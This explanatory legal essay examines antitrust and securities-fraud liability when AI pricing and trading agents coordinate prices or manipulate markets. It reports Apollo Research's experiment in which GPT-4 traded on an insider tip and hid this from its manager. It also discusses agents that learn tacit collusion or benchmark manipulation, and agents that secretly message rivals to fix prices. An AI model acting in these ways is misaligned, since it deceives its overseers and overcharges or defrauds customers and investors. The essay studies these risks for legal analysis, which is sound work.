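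RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants filed class actions against it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The US government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants.

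The Department of Justice's case against RealPage concerned alleged agreements between companies and had little to do with software learning by itself. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which accompanied the settlement, describes two kinds of unlawful agreement. Landlords allegedly agreed to share confidential data, including rental applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy projections, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. They also allegedly agreed with RealPage to use software designed to align their pricing. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. The government alleged that both RealPage and the landlords knew what the design was for.

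Under the settlement, RealPage generally may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when its software recommends a rent. As exceptions, the software may use data from a property in a different metropolitan area if the property being priced has too little history of its own, and it may make limited use of old market surveys. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It may not train its existing models to distinguish between areas smaller than a state.

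The settlement also requires RealPage to let landlords reject its recommendations, and each landlord must set its own conditions for accepting them automatically. Any limit on how quickly rents can fall must apply equally to how quickly they can rise. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years, a period the government can extend by up to 18 months.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved this settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The tenants' class actions have also ended in settlements. These total $359,925,000 for people who rented affected apartments between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Strupp reports that the court has approved the payment. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing.

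Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a ruling that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and injunctions, but not compensation for residents whose claims the tenants' settlements cover. In North Carolina, a group of states disputes RealPage's argument that its federal settlement also resolves their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

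These cases settled, so no court made a final ruling on whether the landlords had an agreement. The federal settlement also has limited value against emergent coordination, because it mostly restricts RealPage to a landlord's own data and public information, which is what the four shops' agents had when they reached $15. One provision is more relevant to the problem of identical agents, since it bars RealPage from giving competing owners in the same area the same borrowed data. But landlords could each obey every term and still have software that learns not to undercut rivals.

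### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Two groups of hotel guests sued over Cendyn's pricing software and got different results. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip alleged that the hotels had conspired with each other and that each hotel's licence agreement with Cendyn unreasonably restrained trade. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025) explains that a Nevada court dismissed both claims in separate orders.

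On appeal, the guests pursued only the claim about the licences. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for much of the western United States, rejected it because the licences did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. Baker McKenzie's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Limits of Antitrust Liability for Algorithmic Pricing Tools* concludes from the ruling that rivals do not break Section 1 merely by each choosing similar tools. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

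A trial judge followed the Nevada court and dismissed a similar complaint against Atlantic City casino-hotels. The hotels had adopted Cendyn's Rainmaker software at different times over 14 years, they could override its recommendations, and the judge thought the guests had not properly alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal.

The guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Rainmaker its nonpublic prices and occupancy figures, knowing that the others did the same and that the software used all of the data to recommend rates. The hotels allegedly accepted the recommendations 90 percent of the time. Cendyn discouraged overrides by reserving them for "need and extreme circumstances" and scoring hotels on how often they overrode the software. A former Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

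Casino economics also mattered, because an empty room can cost a casino-hotel the money its guest would have gambled. That gives the hotel a special reason to cut rates when occupancy falls. Yet according to the complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by 22 percent. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion. That seems too strong, because better software might have shown each hotel that its old rates were too low. But at this stage the guests only had to show that an agreement was plausible, and they will need to prove much more to win.

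The Third Circuit tried to keep ordinary software outside its ruling. A research group supporting the hotels had asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formulas in their spreadsheets. The court answered that the hotels, by contrast, had allegedly pooled confidential data, each knowing that the others would not undercut the resulting rates. It also quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who argued that if "a guy named Bob" may not collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and tell them all how to price, an algorithm probably may not either.

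Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the Third Circuit's ruling as a break from the Ninth Circuit. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) think the ruling may lead to Supreme Court review. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with each other, which narrows the conflict. Holland & Knight (2026) find an emerging consensus among the courts that claims of an agreement between users may survive a motion to dismiss if the software company pooled the users' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data, and otherwise tend to fail.

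This favours the four shops, whose agents read only posted prices. The shops would look much more like the Atlantic City hotels if they subscribed to a vendor that pooled their daily sales figures to set all four prices, and each owner knew about the pooling. Merely building their agents on the same language model would be more like using the same spreadsheet. Yet customers might pay $15 in either case. Pooled data is useful evidence of a common plan, but the pricing experiments show that agents can coordinate without pooling data.

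### Amazon's Nessie

The FTC's case against Amazon comes closest to the predictable-agent scenario. According to the FTC, a pricing algorithm called Nessie predicted for which products other online shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's prices on those products, and kept them high once the others had followed. Amazon needed no agreement to do this because many of the other shops already matched its prices.

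The FTC brought this claim under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not always require an agreement. In September 2024 the court allowed the claim to proceed. But as Sethi explains, the judge treated Nessie as something Amazon did alone, which the FTC could challenge only under the FTC Act and only by showing anticompetitive intent.

Section 5 therefore applies without an agreement but, on this reading, requires a guilty purpose. The FTC says Amazon built Nessie to exploit rivals' price matching, which would be evidence of such a purpose, but the four owners only asked for profit. The owners' customers couldn't sue under Section 5 in any case, because it gives private plaintiffs no right to do so.

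### Can self-learning agents agree?

Harrington's argument about self-learning agents starts with two booksellers. Each manager buys a learning program without knowing that the other has done the same, and neither understands how the program will set prices. Profits dip at first, then prices and profits rise and settle above the competitive level. Both managers are pleased and keep the software.

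Harrington calls this collusion because he defines collusion by the reward-punishment scheme that sustains high prices. But he argues that it does not violate Section 1, because the managers had no mutual understanding. Neither expected anything from the other, and they never communicated in a way that would let a court infer an understanding. He considers this a gap in the law and proposes to close it with rules about pricing strategies themselves.

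This is a persuasive account of present law, but it relies heavily on the managers' ignorance. A shop owner today may well know that his rivals use agents and that such agents can learn to keep prices up. Expecting a rival to keep prices high isn't an agreement, but it could become part of one if someone organised the shops' adoption of the agents. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator proposed restrictions on cheap screenings in a letter to film distributors that named all of them as recipients. The Supreme Court held that it was enough that the distributors joined the plan knowing they were being invited to act together. A vendor that sold its agents to all four shops as a way to end price wars, and told each shop that the others were signing up, would create similar evidence.

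Sethi argues that even self-learning agents can create an agreement under existing law. On this view, courts tolerate tacit collusion only because they can't reliably identify it or order a sensible remedy, and neither problem applies to pricing software. Experts can inspect and test the software, and a court can tell a firm to stop using a collusive algorithm without telling it what to charge. Sethi therefore treats the choice to design or use an avoidable, collusive algorithm as the extra element that turns tacit collusion into an unlawful "tacit agreement", and proposes a different test for each scenario that lacks an express agreement.

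For predictable agents, experts would read the code and look for rules that make a firm's prices depend on its rivals' prices. This would work well on older software, although it would also catch rules to match the cheapest rival, which many shops use to compete. An agent built on a language model may contain no pricing rule, only a general-purpose model and an instruction to make money.

In hub-and-spoke cases, the court would check whether subscribers' average price rises as more firms adopt the program. This check could be useful because, in German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose only when both stations adopted pricing software. But firms may also buy software where demand is already growing, and prices would then rise with the number of subscribers even if the software had no effect on them.

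For self-learning agents, experts would run the algorithm in a simulated market and see whether it systematically converges on rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. This is the weakest of the tests. It could flag the pair of Tran and Yu's agents that matched price cuts but not the pair that ignored them, though customers would be about equally badly off. The result would also depend on how the simulation was set up, since prices in the experiments varied a lot with the wording of the prompt and the number of sellers. Each side in a lawsuit could probably find an expert whose simulation supported its case.

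Sethi's argument about remedies is stronger. A court might be able to order a shop to use the less informed kind of agent, which moved towards competitive prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. The shop would keep most of the convenience of automated pricing.

The larger problem is that Sethi would apply the word "agreement" to firms that have never dealt with each other, on the ground that their software is harmful and avoidable. Courts have long required a commitment between the firms, and a trial judge can't drop that requirement just because its economic rationale no longer holds. Section 1 is also a criminal statute, and it would be strange if a shop owner could join a conspiracy by buying a program whose behaviour he didn't understand. The theory might work better as an argument for changing the law than as an account of what the law already prohibits.

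### When the agents write the agreement down

Unlike Harrington's two programs, which never communicate, language-model agents can message each other, as they did in Anthropic's pricing game. Suppose the four shops' agents do this and agree on a minimum price of $15 without their owners' knowledge.

If four managers had typed those messages, a court would easily find a price-fixing agreement. It would not matter if one of them later cheated, because the Third Circuit said in the casino case that "prices are fixed when they are agreed upon". The difficult question is whether the agreement counts as one between the shops.

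Employees are the obvious comparison. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association promoting conventions. The manager and assistant manager said they had told him not to join the boycott, and he admitted that he had disobeyed, partly because he was annoyed with the supplier's representative. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the company's conviction under the Sherman Act, because a company can be liable for what an employee does within the scope of his job, even if he disobeys instructions.

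By that standard, the shops are in a worse position than Hilton was. The agents' only job was to set prices, the shops got the profits, and nobody had told the agents not to coordinate with competitors. The case would be harder if a shop had used an agent to write product descriptions and the agent had begun negotiating prices with competitors.

It may not help a shop to object that its AI agent isn't an employee or a person, and so has no mind that could meet another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) does treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, but a message from the shop's own instrument looks like a message from the shop itself. US contract law already works this way. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew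 about or reviewed its terms. If a shop's agent can commit it to buying a thousand units, it would be odd if the agent's promise not to undercut a rival did not count as the shop's promise. California's AB 316 also limits a defendant's ability to blame an AI system's autonomy.

The shop's best remaining argument is that a "conscious commitment" requires someone to be conscious of it. Courts have not normally needed to decide whether anyone was, since they infer the commitment from what firms write and do. A civil court would therefore probably find that the shops had an agreement. The customers could then claim three times their loss, as victims of federal antitrust violations generally can. For a year's overcharge, that would be $7.56 million. A criminal conviction looks much less likely, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that criminal antitrust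 offences require intent, and here no human intended to fix prices.

A shop that rents its agent from a vendor might prefer to compare the agent to an outside contractor. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a contractor that had used one bidder's prices to prepare competing bids for other firms. It held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's collusion if the firm directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. The Commission's view that a firm controls its algorithms would make the shop's defence difficult. So would public warnings that pricing agents can collude, because they make the risk easier to foresee.

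Agents may also communicate without writing sentences. In the early 1990s, the US Justice Department accused airlines of negotiating fares through a shared database, using fare codes and future start and end dates to make proposals and threats. The airlines settled, so no court decided when announcing prices becomes negotiating them. The same question would arise if a shop's agent briefly posted $15.04 to propose a price of $15 and waited for other shops' agents to copy the last digit, since the shops would say that $15.04 was just a price.

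### California's new rules

AB 325, in effect since 1 January 2026, amended California's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to address "common pricing algorithms". The term covers any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence prices or commercial terms. The definition doesn't require the data to be confidential, so it is broader than the test federal courts seem to be adopting.

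AB 325 creates two offences. The first is using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. The second is using or distributing one and coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends. The second doesn't require an agreement between competitors, so it could apply to a vendor that punished customers for rejecting its recommendations. But the statute doesn't define coercion, and it is unclear whether scoring hotels on how often they override the software would count.

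The statute also lowers the pleading standard for all Cartwright Act claims, whether or not they involve an algorithm. A complaint must still plausibly allege a conspiracy, but it need not include facts that tend to exclude independent action. Federal courts may continue to apply their own pleading standard to these claims.

A companion statute, SB 763, raises the maximum criminal fine from $1 million to $6 million for companies and from $250,000 to $1 million for individuals. It also lets public prosecutors seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

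If each of the four shops runs its own separate agent, AB 325's new offences don't apply, even if the agents read every rival's price, because no two shops use a common algorithm. If all four subscribe to the same vendor's agent, it may count as a common algorithm, since it uses competitor data even if it reads only posted prices. The definition of a common algorithm leaves open whether different agents built on the same language model share a "methodology". Even shops that use a common algorithm commit no new offence unless they also have an agreement or coerce someone.

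The easier pleading standard might still help the silent shops' customers in a California state court. With a plausible complaint, they could demand the agents' logs and might find previously unknown messages. If the logs contained only prices and private notes, the customers would still have to prove an agreement from matching prices. The definition also treats large and small firms differently, because it covers small shops that rent the same pricing agent but not a large chain that can afford to build its own.

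## Securities law: proving intent when software chose the trades

A securities fraud case requires scienter but not an agreement, since a trader can manipulate a market alone. To prove scienter, the government or an investor has to show what the trader was trying to do, or at least what the trader must have known. When a firm's AI agent chose the trades, the people at the firm may have been thinking only about profit.

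### Real trades and bad purposes

Section 10(b) bans manipulative and deceptive devices that violate the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of securities markets. The most important of these rules, Rule 10b-5, covers schemes to defraud, misleading statements and practices that operate as a fraud. Rauterberg (2025) explains in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that in manipulation cases, regulators and private plaintiffs alike must prove both scienter and a "manipulative act".

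Market manipulation is easy to recognise when a trade is a sham, as when someone secretly sells shares to himself to make a stock look popular. It is harder to recognise in real trades, because any large purchase tends to raise the price and investors make large purchases every day for good reasons. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that real trades can be manipulative solely because of the trader's purpose, so two people could make identical trades and only one of them would break the law. The Third Circuit required more in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), such as inaccurate information or a false impression of market activity.

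The Supreme Court defined scienter in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as an "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". It held that negligence is not enough under Section 10(b) but left open whether recklessness is. Appeals courts have since accepted recklessness in Rule 10b-5 cases, but they define it as something close to knowledge: an extreme departure from ordinary care that presents a danger of misleading investors, which the defendant either knew about or could not have missed because it was so obvious. Rauterberg nonetheless describes the requirement in manipulation cases as intent. A private investor's complaint must also support an inference of scienter at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. A firm that told its software only to make money has a fairly compelling innocent explanation.

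### Spoofing

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something, such as oil, at a set price on a later date. Since 2010, US law has specifically banned spoofing in futures markets. The statute defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The spoofer wants other traders to see the order and react to it.

Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under this ban, used programs that placed a small order he wanted filled and large orders on the other side of the market to push the price towards it. Once the small order had traded, the programs cancelled the large ones. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 percent of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act like a decoy. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017.

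A learning agent might find that placing and then cancelling large orders tends to be profitable, and do it more often, even if nobody asked it to place decoys. An investigator could run a copy of the agent and check whether it ever leaves a large order in place long enough to trade. That would be good evidence of what the agent does, but the statute requires intent, and honest traders also cancel most of their orders as prices change. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, has said that recklessness isn't enough for spoofing.

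Some neighbouring rules are less demanding.

| US rule | What it covers | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Manipulation and deception in securities trading | Intent, or in many cases recklessness |
| Futures spoofing ban | Orders the trader plans to cancel | Intent to cancel before execution |
| Futures ban on disruptive closing trades | Disregard for orderly trading in the closing period | Intent or recklessness |
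| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Fraud and manipulative devices in futures and commodities | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the Securities Act | Certain misstatements and fraudulent practices in selling securities | Negligence |

The last rule looks promising for cases involving AI agents, but it still requires a misstatement or a practice that operates as a fraud on buyers. Investors generally can't sue under it, so they would depend on the SEC to enforce it.

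### An agent that learned to move a benchmark

Rauterberg and several collaborators, including the computer scientists Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman and the law professor Michael Barr, studied whether an agent would learn to manipulate a financial benchmark without being told to. A benchmark is a published figure that other contracts use as their price. They used the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total paid for a stock over a period divided by the number of shares traded.

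A firm can profit from overpaying for shares if doing so raises the price it receives on a larger contract. Suppose other investors trade 200,000 shares of a stock at $20, and the firm has a contract to sell a million shares at the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP). Its agent buys 50,000 shares in the market at an average of $20.50, which is 50 cents more than they are worth, and loses $25,000. But the purchases raise the VWAP to $20.10, so the firm receives an extra $100,000 on its contract, for a net gain of $75,000.

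The researchers built a simulated stock market with an order book, other traders who had their own reasons to buy and sell, and, in some versions, a market maker, a dealer who stands ready to take either side of a trade. They trained agents with two methods, one in which the agent chose from a fixed list of actions and one in which it could choose any value within a range. Both kinds of agent were trained only to make a profit, and both learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the benchmark. Rauterberg thinks a person who did this deliberately would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation.

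The other traders in the market gained as a group because the agent overpaid them, so they had no reason to report it. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) point out in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* that the people who lose are those with the opposite interest in the benchmark. In the example, that is the buyer of the million shares, who may not have been watching the market.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) removed the outside contract. The agent had to start and finish with no shares, so it could profit only from its own effect on the price. In the simulated market, small trades move the price almost as much as large ones. After 500 practice runs of 21 steps each, the agent learned to buy for 20 steps, pushing the price up a little each time, and then sell everything in the last step.

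This worked when the price moved moderately on its own. When it moved a lot, none of the methods tested produced a statistically significant profit. At moderate volatility, the agent also did better than a conventional trader who knew the correct equations for the market but had to estimate their parameters from data. A firm could therefore end up with a manipulative strategy that its own analysts would not have found.

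### Trading agents that hold back

Both experiments had a single manipulator. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies a case closer to that of the four shops. It uses Q-learning, as Calvano and colleagues did, but places the programs in a financial market. In each period, two programs know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period and decide how much to buy or sell. They trade against people who buy and sell at random and investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset. A market maker sees the combined orders and sets the price.

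If the asset is worth more than expected, both programs can profit by buying, but every purchase raises the price for both. In this model, two cartel members would each trade a quarter less than two competitors. The programs learned to hold back like a cartel without communicating. With little random trading, their collusion index averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 sessions, and they earned about 10 percent more than they would have without collusion. The gain was small despite the high index because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only about 13 percent more in this market. For the four shops, an index of 0.94 meant 75 percent more profit.

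Dou and colleagues found two different reasons for the high profits. When random trading was light, the last price reflected how aggressively the programs had been trading. They continued to hold back if the price had moved only moderately with the asset's value, but traded aggressively if it had moved a lot, which lowered profits for both. The researchers tested this by adding unexpected orders to the market. An order of about 0.25 percent of a program's usual trade had no effect on average, while orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all set off similar bursts of aggressive trading. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the collusion index fell to zero.

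With heavy random trading, the last price was useless as a signal, and the programs traded cautiously because of a mistake in what they had learned. Suppose a program buys aggressively and the random traders happen to buy too. The price jumps, the program takes a large loss, and it avoids that strategy from then on. If the random traders happen to sell, the program makes a large profit and tries the strategy again, and later results soon correct the overestimate. Only bad luck has a lasting effect, so both programs end up trading too cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution.

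Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In the second, they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a period, and it earned more at the other's expense. The other program did not retaliate, and the aggressive one returned to its cautious strategy afterwards. Hiding past prices wouldn't help here, and the researchers warn that limiting what agents can remember may make this learning bias worse.

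In the version with little random trading, each program earned about 54 units of profit per period, at the expense of investors who ignored news. About 5 of those units came from collusion. Investors who sued would need an expert to separate those 5 units from the profit that well-informed traders normally make, and the defendants would present their own expert.

The programs also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. This is less of an obstacle for a trading firm than for a shop, because hedge funds often train their software in simulated markets before using it in real ones. Moving to a real market might still break up the first kind of coordination, since Calvano and colleagues' programs mostly stopped colluding when they met new partners. The learning bias would probably persist, because each program would carry it into the real market.

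Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion. He counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in a paper whose abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent, and asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. Fraud law does roughly require intent, but the investors' losses still matter without it.

### Intent in the choice of objective

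One response is to look for intent in the people who designed the agent. In Coscia's case this was easy, because he had described what he wanted to a programmer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore contract case about cryptocurrency trades by conventional software, a majority of the Court of Appeal similarly looked to the programmer's knowledge, since the software only did what it was programmed to do.

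With a learning agent, the closest thing to such an instruction is the objective, which an expert could examine and sometimes find revealing. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent bought first and sold later partly because of how they calculated its reward, and the order reversed when they changed a sign in the calculation. The firm with the VWAP contract chose to give one agent control of its trading and to reward it for the profit on the contract, when it could have rewarded the agent only for buying shares cheaply.

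But firms normally care about their total profit, and it would be odd to infer fraud from that alone. The inference is weaker when several firms contribute to the harm. Suppose four firms each hold a quarter of the contract and each firm's agent buys 12,500 shares at $20.50. The VWAP again rises to $20.10. Each firm loses $6,250 on its shares and gains $25,000 on its contract. If only one agent had bought, its firm would have gained about $7,350 on the contract, barely more than it lost on the shares. Most of each firm's profit comes from the other agents' trades, which no designer included in an agent's objective.

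### Intent in keeping the agent running

A firm that didn't intend to manipulate the market may still discover that its agent is doing so. Its managers may see from the logs that the agent buys at a loss every day before the benchmark closes, and that a contract tied to the benchmark gains several times what those purchases lose. If they then leave the agent on, it looks a lot like they are adopting its strategy.

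There is some precedent for relying on knowledge in this way. In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), the Second Circuit revived a claim about notes that lost value when markets became volatile. Investors alleged that the bank knew from earlier episodes that its own hedging trades would help destroy the notes' value, sold millions more anyway, and profited from the collapse. Although hedging is normal and the trades were real, the bank's alleged knowledge made them look like part of a scheme.

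This is the most useful way to prove intent because it doesn't depend on anyone having planned the strategy. It works less well for the first victims, who lose money before anyone at the firm has looked. It also gives managers a reason not to look. Courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it, but a manager who never thought to check is probably just negligent.

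When several agents are involved, a firm may not detect the coordination by examining its own agent. Each of the four firms with a VWAP contract can see that its agent bought 12,500 shares at a poor price, but it can't see the other three contracts. A firm that ran one of Dou and colleagues' overcautious programs would see even less sign of a problem, because the trades would look sensible and the returns would be slightly better than expected, which few managers investigate.

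Even full knowledge wouldn't settle the case of four trading firms whose agents keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. In the 1990s, economists noticed a similar pattern among human dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who almost never quoted many popular stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the gap at a quarter of a dollar or more. The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in 1996, but under the Sherman Act rather than securities law, alleging that they had a common understanding about how to quote prices. The dealers settled. If agents reached the same result without communicating, the government would again have to look for an agreement.

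### Intent in the agent's own notes

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. In a 2023 experiment, the safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio and gave it an insider tip about a merger. The model often traded on the tip, wrote in its private reasoning that it should conceal this, and gave its manager a different explanation. If a human trader had written such notes in a diary, a prosecutor could use them as strong evidence of intent.

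An agent's notes are somewhat weaker evidence of intent than a person's diary, because they may not describe what actually drives its behaviour. Fish and colleagues could change their agents' prices by changing the notes, but in Tran and Yu's tests, most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. A Q-learning program has no notes. Dou and colleagues' programs each kept a table of 46,500 numbers, and an expert would have to explain to a jury how those numbers amounted to fraud.

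It is also unclear whose state of mind the notes show. When agents agree on a price, a court can treat their messages as the firms' own, because it infers an agreement from what the parties express. Scienter, however, concerns what someone knew or wanted. If a program is only its owner's instrument, as it is under the *Restatement* on agency, it has no knowledge that a court could attribute to the owner. The notes are much stronger evidence once a person at the firm has read them, but the case is then about that person's knowledge.

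Notes are least helpful when the harm is collective. Each of four trading agents might write that the current gap between prices has been profitable and that there is no reason to narrow it. A single trader could think this innocently, and a court could read all four sets of notes without finding a plan.

*United States v. Heppner* (2026) is not a case about AI manipulation, although it involves both securities fraud and Anthropic's Claude. Manatt's *Clicking “Ask AI” Can Nix Privilege, Court Warns* explains that prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner with defrauding investors through self-serving deals involving two private companies he controlled. He later used Claude to prepare his defence, producing 31 documents without direction from his lawyers, and federal agents seized them, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*. Judge Jed Rakoff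 held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' work product covered the documents. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that Rakoff applied ordinary principles that are not specific to AI.

The ruling does matter in one way for trading cases, because conversations with a chatbot can become evidence. A trader who asks an AI model whether his agent's profits look suspicious may be creating the proof of knowledge that prosecutors need.

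### Whether fraud law needs to change

Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, defended existing law in a 2024 speech at Yale. He argued that optimising an algorithm to defraud people is fraud, and that a firm may also be responsible if it knowingly or recklessly disregards the foreseeable risks of a model it deploys. He conceded that truly unpredictable harm is a harder case, and expected the courts to settle some of these questions.

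Practising lawyers have started to plan around the existing rules. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes an article by four of its lawyers on applying Section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute to AI trading. They note that intent is hard to prove when an agent develops a manipulative strategy by itself, and advise financial firms to document what users intended and audit their algorithms regularly. This is sensible advice for a client, but an audit may make scienter easier to prove by giving the firm knowledge it would otherwise lack. Records of legitimate aims make scienter harder to prove, even if the agent goes on to do real damage.

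Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks Rule 10b-5's ban on fraudulent schemes fits AI well, because courts have applied it to people who spread deceptive information as well as those who write it. This gives the government more possible defendants, but it still has to prove each one's scienter. Choudhuri accepts that scienter fits autonomous systems badly and proposes a sliding scale. A company that used an autonomous system without meaningful safeguards to prepare the documents for a share offering would face strict liability, while one that used AI under close supervision to help draft routine disclosures would be liable only if scienter were proved.

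In *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, Joseph Hall (2026), a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, begins his review of the doctrine's weak points with what he calls the vanishing defendant. In a later article, which Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* summarises, he writes that the law of manipulation assumes someone who means to mislead other traders, and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption. He also discusses the limits of designing agents not to commit fraud.

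Rauterberg wants regulators to rely less on punishing individuals after the fact. He expects AI to trade too fast and on too large a scale for case-by-case enforcement, and favours rules that shape the market in advance, with lighter penalties and less emphasis on intent. Exchanges and brokers, which already have supervisory duties, could do much of the oversight.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act in December 2023, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have removed the scienter requirement for people who deploy AI, unless they took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Rauterberg describes the result as essentially a negligence standard. Choudhuri worries that holding deployers liable for conduct they could not have foreseen would discourage useful innovation, although the exception for reasonable steps should protect many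 of them.

The bill would have helped with the single agent that moves a benchmark, a problem the firm could plausibly have tested for. It would have done much less about agents that hold back together, because it still required a violation of the securities laws. Dou and colleagues' programs made real trades for real profits, without any false statements. Where courts treat real trades as manipulative only because of the trader's purpose, removing intent from the test also removes what distinguishes manipulation from ordinary trading. To cover these agents, a legislature would have to specify which effects on the market are unlawful, as EU law partly does.

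## Liability based on the outcome

Under an outcome-based rule, the four shops' price of $15 alone could be enough for a court or regulator to act against them. A workable rule has to specify which effect triggers it, how to measure that effect, which explanations excuse it, and what happens to the firms. Lawyers and economists were arguing about whether anyone could write such a rule for high prices long before software set prices.

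### The old dispute over tacit collusion

Farrell (2023), in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, uses "oligopoly problem" to mean the high prices that result when a few sellers anticipate each other's reactions. The paper traces the point to Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

Turner argued in 1962 that a seller who considers its rivals' reactions when setting prices is only doing what any sensible seller does. He added that a court that condemned this couldn't tell the seller what to do instead, because an order to ignore rivals would require irrational behaviour and an order to charge a reasonable price would turn the judge into a utility regulator. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, agreed in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). He thought such pricing undesirable, but found it "close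 to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy".

Richard Posner argued in 1969 that high prices in a market with few sellers don't happen automatically, because each seller has to choose to go along with them. When one seller raises its price, it is much like making an offer, which the others accept by following. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* summarises his proposal, which was to detect tacit collusion from economic evidence and then apply the ordinary sanctions of Section 1. Fines and damages make high prices less profitable but leave the seller to decide what to charge, so no judge has to write a pricing order.

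Posner later changed his mind. Writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Text Messaging* (2015), he held that tacit collusion doesn't violate the Sherman Act, and asked how a seller with few rivals could comply with the law if it were illegal. The seller might have to charge its costs plus a reasonable return and be ready to prove it, which would again be utility regulation.

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow still defends a test based on economic harm. In *Price-Fixing Policy* (2018), he proposes judging a rule by how much harm it deters and how much useful conduct it discourages, and compares this with the usual approach of banning certain communications. He argues that such a ban tends to catch the wrong sellers, because those who find coordination difficult have to talk, while those who find it easy can stay silent and may do more damage. Pricing agents strengthen this argument, since they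 can coordinate silently where human managers might have needed a meeting.

Kaplow is right about where the harm lies, but Posner's later worry remains. A judge who imposes fines or damages doesn't have to set a price in advance, but a shop owner who could lose a year's profit for charging too much still needs to know what the limit is.

### What software changes about the remedy

Sethi answers the remedy objection by pointing out that a court can order a firm to change its program, even though nobody can order a manager to forget what her rivals will do next. The example of the four shops shows that this answer has some merit.

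Suppose a court ordered each shop to use a program that picks whatever price earns the most this month, taking the other shops' latest prices as fixed. Suppose also that a shop that alone cuts its price sells 12,500 more units for each dollar of the cut, as in the earlier example of a cut from $15 to $14. The programs would all move from $15 to $13.20, then to $12.48, then to $12.19, and would soon be within a few cents of $12, without the court ever naming a price. Turner would have been right to call this order irrational for a human manager, but a program can follow it easily.

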